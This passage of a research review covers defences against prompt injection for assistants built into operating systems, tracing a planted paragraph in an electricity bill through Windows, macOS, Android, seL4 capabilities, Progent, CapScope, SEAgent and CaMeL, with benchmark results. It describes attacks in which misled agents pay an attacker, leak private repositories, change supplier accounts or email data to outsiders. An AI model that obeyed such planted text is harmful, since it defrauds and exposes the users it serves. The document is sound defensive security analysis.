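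Microsoft therefore set conditions for a connector to appear in the Windows registry of approved connectors. Its developer must sign the code, so that Windows can trace and revoke it, and must declare the privileges it needs. The connector must also pass security testing, and it may not change the definitions of its tools while running. Without that last rule, a connector could offer a harmless-looking tool when the user approves it and swap in a different one later.

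Calls between agents and registered connectors go through a Windows proxy, which checks who is calling, enforces permissions and logs the call. In the original plan, users would approve each pairing of an agent with a tool. Microsoft's *Ignite 2025* (2025) announced the public preview that November and explained that Windows asks for consent the first time an agent tries to use something sensitive, such as files or an app. It also introduced two built-in connectors, one for files and one for system settings.

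These rules deal mainly with malicious or badly made connectors. A signed mail connector that works as intended would still pass on the electricity bill with the planted paragraph, because it is designed to return the full text of messages. If the bank also offered a connector, the user might approve it in January for a genuine payment. A payment to the attacker in February would use the same agent and tool, so consent on first use would not prompt the user again.

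The proxy is still better placed than a file check or a network filter to catch the fraud. A tool call separates its arguments, so a policy could compare the account number with a list of saved payees. Microsoft's plan mentions "support for per-resource granularity", and if a payee counted as a resource, each new one would need its own approval. These checks would work only when the assistant used the bank's connector, because a payment made through the bank's website would bypass the proxy.

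### App-by-app permissions on the Mac

Apple starts from a different position because macOS already requires apps to get permission before they reach certain private data, whether or not their developers want that restriction. The weakness has been in the broadest permissions, such as Full Disk Access, which lets an app read almost everything stored on the Mac, including mail, messages and browsing history. Requesting Full Disk Access is easier for an agent's developer than requesting a series of separate permissions.

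In October 2026, Apple announced that it would make Full Disk Access harder to grant. Moren (2026), in *Apple is changing Full Disk Access in macOS*, quotes the notice to developers, in which Apple calls the permission an "extraordinary level of access" and warns that the risks will grow as agents become more capable and autonomous. Moren compares granting it to an agent to giving the agent power of attorney, and says the user may learn only afterwards what the agent did. The notice followed a report in *Inc.* that Meta's agent Muse had read a journalist's private messages without permission, though Moren says it is unclear how this happened.

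Control over other apps was just as broad. In macOS 27.2, a single switch called "Device Control and Data Access" allowed an app to read and send email, edit contacts, monitor the keyboard, record the screen and control any other app. Hackett (2026) reports in *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* that Apple is dividing this permission into two categories in version 27.3. Accessibility is for assistive technologies such as screen readers. System & App Protection Override is for automation tools, including agents, and lets the user choose which apps a tool may control. A user could, for instance, let an assistant control Mail but not Messages.

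The second test version, released in November, brought the following changes, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents*, and Viticci (2026), in *macOS 27.3’s Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared*:

- The user can limit some apps to particular protected folders or particular other apps, though full access remains available behind stronger warnings.
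- The user can make an app ask each time it needs access.
- The menu bar shows when one app is controlling another, and lists the apps that have Full Disk Access.

The third beta of macOS 27.3, from early December, added Private Folders. Pandey (2026), in *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps*, describes it as a way for an app to request specific sensitive folders instead of the whole disk. Levytam (2026), in *macOS 27.3 Beta 3 Lets You Give Apps Access to Specific Private*, and AppleInsider's *macOS Private Folders tells you how much you risk* (2026) report that the prompt also shows how many emails or messages the app could reach. This count shows users how much they would expose more clearly than a folder name does, particularly if they have many years of mail.

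To pay the electricity bill on a Mac, the assistant needs access to Mail and a browser. That access also lets it read the planted paragraph and pay the attacker, and none of the new controls identifies the payee. A prompt on each use and the menu bar indicator would both show that the assistant is trying to control the browser, which the user expects after asking for a payment. Browser access is also very broad because it covers every website where the user is logged in.

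Keeping the assistant out of Messages could still stop the fraud in some cases. Many banks text a code to the customer before the first payment to a new account, and a Mac can display texts that arrive on the owner's iPhone. An assistant with access to Messages could read the code and complete the payment. Without that access it would have to ask the user, who might notice that the bank was treating a familiar supplier as a new payee. The protection depends on keeping the code, which acts as a second key, out of the assistant's reach, as the principle of separation of privilege requires, so it is lost if the bank sends its codes by email.

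Pogorelec notes that the new limits apply only to new requests, so an assistant that received full access under an earlier version keeps it until the user revokes it. Developers of disk backup and assistive software can apply to Apple for entitlements, special rights that let their software work as before. These exceptions are reasonable, since a backup program that can copy only selected folders is not much use, but Apple will have to ensure that agents don't qualify for them.

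### Reading the screen on Android

Phones began with tighter limits than desktop computers. Moren observes that even an iPhone app with every available permission cannot touch certain parts of the system, which is not true on the Mac. Android similarly runs each app under its own user ID and keeps its private files from other apps. An assistant therefore has two main ways to act in a banking app.

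One way for an assistant to act in an app is to call an interface that the app provides. With Android 16, Google introduced AppFunctions, which let developers publish individual actions, such as creating a note or sending a message, for authorised assistants to call. Windows connectors work similarly. The app's developer decides which actions exist and what information each one takes, so a bank could offer "pay a saved payee" and leave out "pay any account". An account number planted by an attacker would then be useless, because the function would have no field for it.

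The other way is to use the app as a person would, by reading the screen and tapping on it. An assistant that comes with the phone may have a system permission to inject taps, which Android reserves for software signed by the device's maker. An ordinary app can get a similar power if the user turns it on as an accessibility service. It can then read the text and buttons in whatever app is open, press those buttons, fill in forms and perform gestures.

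Android's accessibility permission is broad because it was designed for people with disabilities. A blind person needs a screen reader to work in every app, including banking apps and apps whose developers never thought about blind users. Someone who cannot touch the screen needs a service that can press any button. If Android made users approve each app separately, they might be unable to read the approval request without the service they were being asked to approve. An assistant that uses this permission gets the same broad access, even though it doesn't have the same need for it.

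Screen control also weakens the bank's own safeguards. The app may show the new payee's name and ask the customer to confirm, but the assistant can read the page and press "confirm" itself, which looks to the bank like the customer's decision. A fingerprint check would still require the customer, but someone who has just asked for the bill to be paid will probably provide the fingerprint. Android lets developers mark parts of an app as sensitive, which hides them from accessibility services that are not declared as tools for disabled people. This gives banks some defence against agents installed as apps, but an agent with the device maker's privileges may not need accessibility access. ByteDance's Doubao phone assistant set off a dispute with app makers by working through the screen.

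A phone maker could help by having the operating system display the confirmation in a part of the screen that injected taps cannot reach. The operating system would then need a reliable source for the payee and the amount, and the assistant is not a safe source because the attacker has misled it.

### Permissions that are too coarse for a payment

The main objection to this approach is that operating systems set permissions for the wrong things. They can distinguish files, folders, apps and network addresses, but the harm in the bill-paying example depends on the account number in one payment. The permission that lets the assistant pay the electricity company also lets it pay a thief. Limiting the assistant to fewer folders or apps does not help once it has the two it needs for the job.

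Platform makers can reply that confinement was never meant to establish whether a payment is correct. Microsoft presents MXC as a way to limit the impact if something goes wrong, and combines it with other measures, including scans for injected text by its Defender security software and human confirmation of sensitive actions. The boundaries do limit the impact. An assistant confined to mail and one bank cannot encrypt the user's documents, read the keyboard or take passwords from other programs, even if an attacker controls every word the model produces. But the boundaries do not reduce the loss from a payment they permit, which may be as large as the account's balance or the bank's transfer limit.

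The platforms are also making their permissions finer. Within about two months of announcing the feature, Microsoft replaced Windows' single switch for all agents with a choice for each agent, and Apple is adding the option to grant access to chosen folders instead of the whole disk. Microsoft's principles call for privileges that are "granular, specific and time bound", and would let an agent reach card details only for specific actions, apps or websites that the user has authorised. Such a permission could cover a single payment. To enforce it, the operating system must be able to identify a payment, and only the bank's software can supply that information, through a connector or an app function. The finest permissions therefore depend on cooperation from thousands of app developers. Where an app offers no such interface, the assistant has to operate it through the screen, where permissions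 are coarsest.

Finer permissions also produce more prompts and warnings. As far as Pogorelec knows, early testers of macOS 27.3 complained mostly about the menu bar indicator, which they could not dismiss even for window managers they had approved long before. Viticci mentions a Terminal command that apparently turns the indicator off, but an assistant with access to Terminal could presumably run it too, unless Apple reserves it for the user. Moren has become more careful about granting permissions as Apple has added controls, and now refuses by default, but admits to being an unusual user. Other users may instead learn to approve requests more quickly.

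Apple's own assistant is another reason to doubt that the platform can set limits for every agent. Viticci has some sympathy for critics who note that Siri AI has abilities equivalent to Full Disk Access without going through the same prompts or appearing in the same settings panel. The reason for confining an assistant is that its model may follow planted text, and that risk does not depend on who made it. Apple may protect Siri AI by other means, and it has more control over its own software than over Meta's. But if the prompts and menu bar indicators cover only other companies' agents, users have fewer ways to limit or notice what the built-in one does.

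## The view that each task should get only the functions it needs

An operating-system permission usually lasts until someone revokes it. If a user gives the assistant access to a bank account to pay one bill, it can still use the account a week later while sorting photographs. Supporters of task-by-task grants want the assistant's permissions to start and end with each task. An assistant summarising the inbox would have a function for reading mail but none for sending money, so an instruction to pay someone, planted in an email, would fail even if it fooled the model.

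*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (2026) argues that the least authority an agent needs changes with each request, so a grant that lasts for a whole session will usually be too wide. Its proposed system, IntentCap, issues short-lived "leases" instead. A model drafts them from the user's request, the workflow's instructions, the tool descriptions and the state of the device, and ordinary code validates them before any action takes effect.

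A grant can be too wide in several respects. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists five levels at which designers should apply least privilege. For the electricity bill, they would mean the following:

- Tool inventory: the assistant has functions for reading mail and paying, and none for deleting files.
- Invocation: it can pay only at the step that calls for a payment.
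- Argument: the money can go only to the electricity company, and only up to a plausible amount.
- Data: the model receives the details it needs from the bill, without the rest of the email.
- Delegation: a helper agent that reads the mail does not inherit the payment function.

Kernel capabilities are well suited to controlling delegation and which tools an assistant has. They do much less to control the arguments passed to those tools, so designers usually add rules that inspect each tool call.

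### Kernel capabilities in seL4

Many agent frameworks run all their agents and tools in one process, so an attacker who hijacks one agent gains the authority of all of them. Alhindi instead puts every agent and every tool in its own protection domain. Protection domains are the basic unit of Microkit, a toolkit for building systems on the seL4 kernel. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 Microkit* describes a protection domain as a program's code and memory, together with its access rights and its right to use the processor.

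A domain starts with no access to any other. It also has no user account, so it has no ambient authority. To let an agent use a tool, the designer connects the two domains with a channel. If access to the whole tool would give the agent too much power, the designer gives each function its own channel. Alhindi's simulated bank has four functions, which check the bank's status, add a payee, approve a payment and make the payment.

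1. Before the system starts, the designer writes a policy file that lists the functions each agent may call. A generator turns this into a system description, the configuration file from which, as seL4's *Microkit User Manual (v2.3.0)* explains, Microkit builds the image that the machine loads.
2. At start-up, each domain receives one capability for every channel on its list. The capabilities sit in kernel memory, where no agent can forge one.
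3. The model chooses a function, and the agent's program makes a call on that function's channel.
4. The kernel checks whether the domain holds the capability, and refuses the call if it does not.
5. If the domain does hold it, the kernel passes the call to the tool with a badge, a number that tells the tool which agent is calling.

When the bank records who approved a payment, it uses the agent's badge and ignores any name in the message. Because an agent cannot change its badge, a hijacked agent cannot act in another agent's name.

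Agents also need to give each other tasks. A channel suits this badly because the caller has to wait for the reply, which may take minutes. Alhindi therefore connects each pair of agents that may work together with a delegation link made of two areas of shared memory. One agent writes tasks to the first area, and the other writes replies to the second. If an agent tries to write anywhere it has no right to, the kernel halts it and the other agents keep running.

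Alhindi illustrates the benefit with a known attack on agents connected to the code-hosting site GitHub. An agent reading one project's public issues found a planted issue with instructions to copy data from the owner's private projects into a public one. The agent could do this because its access token worked for all of the owner's projects. On seL4, the token could stay inside a tool's domain, and the agent that reads public issues would have no channel to the private projects.

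### What the kernel stopped on AgentDojo

Alhindi tested these limits on AgentDojo's banking and Slack settings, which together have 37 user tasks and 249 attack cases. The agent used GPT-4o mini and ran every case three times in each of two configurations. In one, the agent's domain held a channel for every function. In the other, it held channels only for the functions that AgentDojo's reference solution uses for the task. The prompt was the same in both and listed every function, so only the capabilities differed.

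Attacks succeeded in 48% of runs when the model had every function available, and in 7% when it had just the functions its task needed. The kernel refused all 2,095 calls that the misled model made to functions it had not been given.

The refusals explain only part of the drop in successful attacks. Of the 358 attacks that succeeded when every function was available, the kernel stopped 233, or 65%, by refusing a function the attack needed. Another 35 succeeded again, using only functions the task required. The remaining 90 failed without any such refusal, in some cases because the model did not follow the planted text that time. The 65% is therefore a safer estimate of the kernel's own effect than the whole drop.

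The narrower grants may also have reduced the number of tasks the agent finished. Without an attack, it completed 58% of tasks with the narrower grants and 68% with every function. Alhindi found that this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.267), but 37 tasks are too few to rule out a real loss of ten points. Some tasks failed because the model called a function it did not need and the kernel blocked the call. An ordinary product could avoid part of this loss by showing the model only the functions it has been granted. Alhindi chose not to do this in order to isolate the effect of the kernel.

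In a harsher test, Alhindi assumed the attacker had taken over the agent's code. A script replaced the model, did the user's task, and then made every call the attacker's goal required. When all functions were available, the script succeeded in 248 of the 249 cases. When only the task's functions were available, the kernel stopped 181 of those 248 attacks, or 73%. It stopped 80% in the Slack setting and 68% in the banking setting.

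The other 27% is a better guide than the 7% to how well these grants would protect a better model, because the script's result does not depend on whether a model ignores the planted text or how well it carries out the attacker's task. GPT-4o mini often ignored the text or failed to carry out its instructions, which kept the attack success rate down. A more capable model might ignore such text more often, but once misled it would also be better at finishing the attacker's task.

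Every attack that got through used only functions the user's own task needed, such as the payment function. The kernel does not interpret the message sent over the channel, which includes the recipient's account number.

Designers could narrow the capability further by having the bank tool offer a separate channel for each saved payee and giving the assistant only the one for the electricity company. This would be close to the reference Hardy's remedy calls for. However, Alhindi's channels cannot change after start-up, so designers would have to rebuild the system for every new payee. seL4 lets programs create and revoke capabilities while running, but designers could then no longer read the complete policy in advance. Alhindi suggests adding checks on arguments or data flow in a trusted domain that no agent can bypass.

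The grants in this test were also the best case, because they came from the benchmark's answer key. Someone who has to choose an agent's functions before knowing the task would probably grant more, and more attacks would get through.

### A safe set of agents that makes an unsafe team

Even when each agent has limited permissions, the combination can still be dangerous. Alhindi built a team of five agents to pay a firm's suppliers. Every agent followed Meta's Rule of Two, but a note planted in a supplier's email still reached the coordinating agent. The table shows what each agent held.

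| Agent | What it can do | Rule of Two properties |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Read the inbox | Untrusted input |
| Invoice | Read the firm's records, write to the ledger | Private data, changes |
| Coordinator | See the bank's status, add payees, stop other agents, write to the ledger | Private data, changes |
| Approval | Read the firm's records, approve payments, write to the ledger | Private data, changes |
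| Payment | See the bank's status, make payments, write to the ledger | Private data, changes |

Alhindi wrote a program that finds such combinations before the system starts. It draws an arrow from one agent to another whenever the first can write something that the second can read, over a delegation link or through a shared tool such as the ledger. It then follows the arrows to find which agents untrusted text can reach and which agents private data can reach. The team of agents breaks the rule if untrusted text and private data can both reach an agent that can change state or send something out.

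All the agents except the email agent failed this check. The coordinator was exposed through the delegation links, and the approval and payment agents through the ledger, where the invoice agent left notes. The check takes its arrows from the same files that determine what the kernel enforces, so no agent can use a channel or link that is missing from the check. People could not easily do the check by hand, because Microkit's list of capabilities for this small team is 60,207 lines long.

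In the live test, the coordinator changed the supplier's account in 7 of 40 runs, which confirmed the route through the delegation links. According to the planted note, the firm's owner had confirmed the new account by phone. In one run, the coordinator also replaced the accounts of two honest suppliers.

Alhindi then replaced the email agent with a parser, a small program with no model in it. The parser reads each email and returns only the invoice number, the order number, the total and the supplier's name. In another 40 runs, no part of the note reached any agent and no account changed. If the parser had also returned the account number printed in the email, and the team had paid that account, the fraud could still have succeeded without any model reading the attacker's note.

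Parsing works for invoices because they contain a few predictable fields, but it cannot help an assistant summarise a letter or answer a friend's question, because the model needs the text itself. Here the designer would have to remove private data or the power to act from every agent the text can reach, or cut the links that carry the text.

Alhindi's system is still a prototype that runs on an emulated processor, in a debug configuration that seL4's proofs do not cover. Every conversation with the model also passes through a program outside seL4 that Alhindi has to trust. Most existing agent software would need to be rewritten or run in a Linux virtual machine. Capabilities are also hard to program with. Alhindi cites studies of CHERI, a processor design with built-in capabilities, in which developers understood the principle but struggled to write working code.

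### Progent's rules for tool calls

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, put the check between the agent and its tools, where ordinary software can read the arguments of each call. A Progent rule names a tool, states whether to allow or forbid it, and gives conditions on its arguments. The conditions can compare numbers, look for a value in a list, match a pattern in text, or combine such tests with "and", "or" and "not". For the electricity bill, a rule could read:

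```
allow send_money
  when { recipient == "20114477" and amount <= 150 }
  fallback request user inspection
```

Suppose the user has saved 20114477 as the electricity company's account. A call to pay 92 to that account meets both conditions, so the payment goes ahead. If the model has copied the attacker's account number from the email, the first condition fails, and Progent refuses the payment because no other rule allows it. An attempt to forward last month's messages also fails, because Progent blocks any tool that no rule mentions. This follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults.

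The last line of the rule determines what happens after a refusal. Progent can stop the agent, ask the user what to do, or return a message telling the model why the call failed. Shi and colleagues normally use the message so that the model can try other tools or arguments and finish the user's task. In the bill-paying case, the model could look up the saved payee and try again with the right number. A misled model could also keep trying the attacker's account, but those calls would fail too. The sample rule asks the user instead, which is safer only if the user notices that the account is wrong.

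Rules can contradict each other, so each has a priority. When priorities are equal, Progent checks rules that forbid a call before rules that allow it. It also warns rule authors when the conditions of two rules for the same tool overlap. It detects overlaps with a solver, a program that determines whether any set of arguments would satisfy both conditions.

The right account number may not be known when the task starts. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, the user asks the assistant to send money to Apple on the basis of past transactions. The policy at first allows a transfer to anyone. The agent then looks up the recipient with a trusted function that can return only an account number, and Progent narrows the rule to that account. An attacker who could plant text in anything the agent reads before the lookup could exploit the broad rule, so it would be safer for the policy to forbid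 all transfers until the lookup is done.

This method needs a trustworthy source of information. If the user has never paid the electricity company before, the only account number available may be the one in the email. Progent can compare that number with others but does not record who supplied it. Labels on data address this problem.

On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent's model, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% and kept task completion similar. On Agent Security Bench (ASB), which also lets the attacker add a malicious tool to the agent's set, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. A model wrote the task-specific rules in both tests. On AgentDojo, Shi and colleagues also approved every request to widen the rules, to imitate a careless user. When a careful person reviewed the rules instead, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded.

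AgentDojo's tool filter, a simpler defence, uses a model to choose the tools for the task and removes the rest. It stopped fewer attacks than Progent and let the agent finish fewer tasks, because it could only allow or remove a whole tool, not set conditions on its use. Alhindi's kernel has the same limitation but, unlike the filter, still works if the attacker controls the agent's code.

Progent's AgentDojo results exclude two injections that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel. Shi and colleagues removed them as unrealistic, because an attacker who controls the source of the information could falsify it instead, and even a person could not detect that. They also treat attacks that stay within a task's permissions, and attacks that only change what the assistant tells the user, as outside Progent's scope. On ASB, most of the remaining failures involved malicious tools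 whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of genuine tools.

When an operating-system assistant works through the screen, its tool call may contain only the position of a click, with no recipient or amount for a rule to check. Shi and colleagues suggest that future policies could confine clicks to one app's part of the screen, but the attacker's account and the correct one could still be in the same text box.

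### Separate permissions for each helper agent

A single policy for a whole job has to allow every function that any part of the job needs. If one helper agent reads the electricity bill and another pays it, a shared policy also gives the agent that reads the bill the payment function. Progent can apply separate policies to separate agents, but Shi and colleagues used one policy for all the agents in their multi-agent test.

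Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, measured how much difference separate permissions make for coding agents. Their system, CapScope, is part of the harness. Before the agent opens any file, a model reads the user's request and the names of the project's files and predicts which files and commands the job will require. Ordinary code turns this prediction into a fixed upper limit on permissions. Each helper agent receives only part of what the limit allows, and CapScope checks every tool call against the permissions of the agent that made it.

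Bouras and colleagues call these permissions capabilities, though they differ from Hardy's and seL4's. The model still refers to a file by name, and CapScope looks up the name in a table that the model cannot change. CapScope is therefore a reference monitor with a separate list for each agent.

In CapScope's main example, a developer asks an assistant to fix some failing login tests. One helper, the runner, runs the tests, and another, the patcher, edits the source code. An attacker has planted a fake notice in the test output that a signing key has changed, with a new key to put in an ordinary source file. If the new key were added, the attacker could forge login tokens. A list of forbidden files would not block the edit because it would not include an ordinary source file. A policy shared by both helpers would not block it either, because the repair requires permission to edit source files.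 Under CapScope, the runner reads the notice but has no permission to write, so the edit fails.

The experiment used five small Python repair tasks. Bouras and colleagues placed the attack in five kinds of text, including source comments, test output and agent instruction files. They ran each combination three times under four sets of permissions, using the model Qwen3.5-Flash.

| Permissions | Attack carried out | Repair completed | Mean time |
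|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| A fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One policy for the task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope, with separate permissions | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The fixed list barely helped because the attacks involved ordinary project work, such as running a utility or changing a file. The shared policy helped, but most of the reduction came from giving each agent its own permissions. The model was still easy to mislead under CapScope, attempting the attacker's action in 34 of the 75 runs.

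All three successful attacks came through a project file that harnesses automatically load as instructions for agents. Bouras and colleagues describe two ways an attack can still succeed. A helper may receive more than it needs, such as a whole folder instead of one file. The planted text may also influence how the coordinating agent describes a subtask, leading it to request the permission the attacker wants. The frozen limit still applies to such requests, but it must be wide enough for the whole job.

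Seven repairs failed under CapScope. In two, the initial prediction had left out permission to edit the source code. In another two, the runner found the right edit, but the edit never reached the patcher. The other three passed their tests but ran out of time. Much of the extra time seems to come from agents repeating a blocked request, which happened in 27 of the 34 runs where the model attempted the attack. The median run took 208 seconds, and the mean was higher because five runs reached the 900-second limit.

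CapScope does less to keep data private. It restricts the file-reading tool, but agents may also use search commands that can reach files outside the permitted folders. A permitted test command can also run malicious code already in the project. Bouras and colleagues therefore recommend adding a sandbox, such as the containers that Microsoft and others provide.

The equivalent for an operating-system assistant would be to split reading email and making payments between two components, neither of which can do the other's job. The payment component would still need an account number, and if the email component supplied it, the attacker could misuse the payment component's authority even though the email component could not make payments itself.

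### Mandatory access control

Another approach is to write rules about the route information has taken. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this with mandatory access control. Under mandatory access control, a central policy applies to every program and programs cannot change it, whereas on most computers the owner of a file decides who can use it. SELinux brought mandatory access control to Linux, and the paper's system, SEAgent, adapts it to agents.

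SEAgent attaches labels to tools, agents and databases. A tool's labels show whether it works on local data, outside services or physical devices; whether it reads, writes or executes; how much harm it could do; and whether its output may be private or contain hostile text. As the agents work, SEAgent builds a graph of how information has passed among tools and agents. Before each tool call, it checks the graph for a path that a policy forbids.

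The main policy against injection blocks any path from an external tool with unfiltered output to a tool that can write or execute something of moderate or high sensitivity. The path may pass through any number of agents. This policy could have caught the planted note in Alhindi's team, because the path ran from the inbox through the email and invoice agents to the function that adds a payee. In Ji and colleagues' example, a malicious web-search agent asks a trusted agent to unlock the front door before every search. The trusted agent is allowed to unlock it, but SEAgent blocks the request because it came from an untrusted agent.

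In the electricity bill example, such a broad rule makes SEAgent block both the false payment and the genuine one if the mail tool is labelled "external" and "unfiltered", since both follow the same path from the mailbox to the bank. An administrator could instead set the policy to ask the user, who could then refuse, allow the payment once or always allow this pattern. Always allowing it is risky, because next month's fraudulent bill would follow the same pattern. An exception limited to the saved account would be much safer, and is possible because policies can also test arguments.

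Ji and colleagues report that the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo fell from 39.14% to 0%. A system that refused every payment after reading a message would also score 0%. It is unclear how many of AgentDojo's user tasks the same policies would have blocked, because Ji and colleagues measured usefulness on a different benchmark, API-Bank.

SEAgent's results on API-Bank are mostly favourable. When Ji and colleagues condensed each conversation into a single request, SEAgent's tool calls were about as accurate as an unprotected agent's, and it wrongly blocked only two tasks. In both, the agent looked something up on Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling the Wikipedia tool as trusted, which would remove these false alarms. But anyone can edit Wikipedia, so this would also let an attacker's text influence sensitive actions.

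In longer conversations, planted text can affect a later request. If SEAgent kept the whole graph between requests, it would block unrelated tasks because of an old web search. If it cleared the graph but kept the conversation, it could miss an instruction that came from that search. It therefore clears both after each request. A memory module stores past requests and tool results with their sources, a model selects the ones the next request needs, and SEAgent adds their sources back to the graph. With this module, 68.29% of tool calls were correct, compared with 72.97% for the unprotected agent. In tasks that needed two tools, 50.00% were correct, compared with 74.39%.

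Much also depends on correct labels. Ji and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model label 80 tools and compared its choices with people's. Agreement was high overall but weakest on sensitivity. For example, the model gave a low sensitivity rating to a tool that opens web pages, although the tool could take the user to a phishing site. Such a mistake matters more in SEAgent than in Progent because SEAgent allows any action that no policy forbids. A payment tool with the wrong sensitivity label could send money to the account in the planted paragraph without triggering the policy.

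## The view that the planning model should never read untrusted content

Folder permissions, seL4's channels and Progent's rules all take effect after the model has read the electricity bill. By then the planted paragraph may already have changed what the model tries to do. Dual-model designs intervene earlier, by keeping the email containing the bill from the planner and having a quarantined model read it. An injection can then fool only the quarantined model, which has no tools to misuse.

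The planner still needs an amount and an account number from the bill. The designs differ mainly in how they get these details from the email into the payment without showing the planner any text a stranger wrote.

### Two models and a controller

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed connecting the two models through a controller, an ordinary program that runs the tools and stores their results. The controller and the models handle a request to summarize the latest email as follows.

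1. The controller passes the request to the planner.
2. The planner calls the tool that fetches the latest email and names the result `$VAR1`.
3. The controller fetches the email and stores it under that name, without showing the planner the text.
4. The planner requests a summary of `$VAR1` from the quarantined model.
5. The controller inserts the email's text into that request, runs the quarantined model and stores the summary as `$VAR2`. It tells the planner only that the summary is ready.
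6. The planner instructs the controller to show `$VAR2` to the user.

The planner can pass on both variables but cannot read either. The summary must stay hidden too, because planted text could make the quarantined model repeat an instruction in its output. Willison lets the planner read only answers that the controller can verify, such as a category from a fixed list. If the planner requests a label of either "bill" or "newsletter" for an email, the one-word answer cannot contain an instruction.

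Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and one mistake that lets an email's text reach the planner undoes the protection. It also leaves the user exposed to planted instructions. If the planted paragraph tells the user to ring a certain number before the power goes off, the quarantined model may include that in its summary, and the controller will display it.

### CaMeL's programs and value tags

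In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind identified another flaw in the 2023 design. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) recounts their example. A user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the notes of a meeting. The planner correctly decides to find the address and send the document. But the quarantined model has to read the notes, and text planted there can make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then takes the steps the user wanted but sends the document to the wrong person. The electricity bill example has the same weakness, with an account number in place of the address.

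DeepMind's system, CaMeL, keeps the two models and adds a record of where every value came from. The planner writes the whole task as a program, in a restricted form of Python, before any tool runs. An interpreter, which contains no model, then executes the program. For the electricity bill, the program might look like this:

```
message = find_email(sender="electricity company", date="today")
bill = quarantined_model("Find the amount and account number",
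                         message, returns=Bill)
send_money(recipient=bill.account, amount=bill.amount)
```

The interpreter carries it out in three steps.

1. It fetches the message, planted paragraph included, and attaches a value tag. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain, the tag records the value's sources and who may read it.
2. It gives the message to the quarantined model, which has to return a `Bill`, a form with one field for the amount and one for the account. The planted paragraph misleads the model, so it fills in the attacker's account number. The interpreter tags both fields as coming from the email.
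3. Before it sends any money, it runs the policy for `send_money`. This is a short function that inspects the arguments and their tags and either allows or denies the call. The account number came from a stranger's email, so the policy denies the payment. A designer could also have the interpreter ask the user.

CaMeL's designers call the tags capabilities, but unlike the capabilities of Hardy and seL4, a tag gives no access to anything. The policy uses it only to decide how far to trust a value. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which models such agents mathematically, runs a similar program in which the quarantined model extracts a recipient's address from an email. The address stays marked as untrusted through the later steps, and a theorem guarantees that changes to untrusted data cannot influence any value marked as trusted.

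An instruction in untrusted content to forward last month's messages would fail. The program has no line that forwards mail, and the planner will not add one because it never reads the instruction.

The same policy would block a genuine bill, because its account number also comes from the email. One of Nikolaou and colleagues' sample rules is stricter and forbids a payment if either the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source. For regular bills, the planner could write a line of code that looks up the electricity company among the user's saved payees, and the policy could accept an amount from the email up to a limit. Somebody has to write and update such policies, which CaMeL's designers list as a limitation. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is nervous about any design that requires ordinary users to think about security policies.

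Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL, using OpenAI's o3 as its model, completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No injection within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent. Its designers also demonstrated side channels in the system, through which information can leak without appearing in an argument that a policy checks.

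When the program is written in advance, the user or another program can also inspect it before it runs. CaMeL checks each tool call only when the interpreter reaches it, so a long job may run almost to the end before a policy stops it. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, examines every path through the program before it runs. In the bill-paying program, it would find that the recipient comes from the quarantined model and send the planner a description of the path that violates the policy, so the planner could try again. CaMeLoT assumes that a loop may run any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe program.

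The split can also help with privacy. The quarantined model's job is easier than the planner's, so a small model on the user's own device might do it. The company that runs the planner would then receive the user's request but none of the mail.

### What the planner loses by not reading

Some requests cannot be planned without reading the untrusted text. CaMeL can copy the items in a colleague's email to the user's to-do list without its planner reading them, but it cannot carry them out, because the planner would have to read them to choose the tools. Kolluri and colleagues note that FIDES, a related system from Microsoft, lets its planner read a variable containing untrusted text in such cases, but then restricts what the agent may do.

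The planner also has to write code that handles a tool's output before it has seen any. An ordinary agent can read a list of transactions and identify the date column. A CaMeL planner needs the format beforehand, so Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, had to add it to every tool description before their tests. They then ran five models on 112 professional tasks that required several agents to cooperate. CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. None of this loss came from refused payments or emails, because they had switched off CaMeL's policies. Stronger models seem better at planning without seeing the output, though 13 points is still a large loss.

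Peters-Gill and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether CaMeL's protection survives when agents delegate work to each other. They built three agents, each running CaMeL. One queried a database, one sent notifications, and an orchestrator took the user's request and delegated parts of it. The user asked for a summary of some job applicants to be sent to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. The orchestrator's planner never saw the database's contents, but its program pasted the summary into the written instruction for the notification agent. That agent treats the orchestrator as its user, so its planner read the summary, along with an instruction that an attacker had planted in the database. The notification agent's planner then wrote a program that sent the summary to Julie and also emailed it to an outsider.

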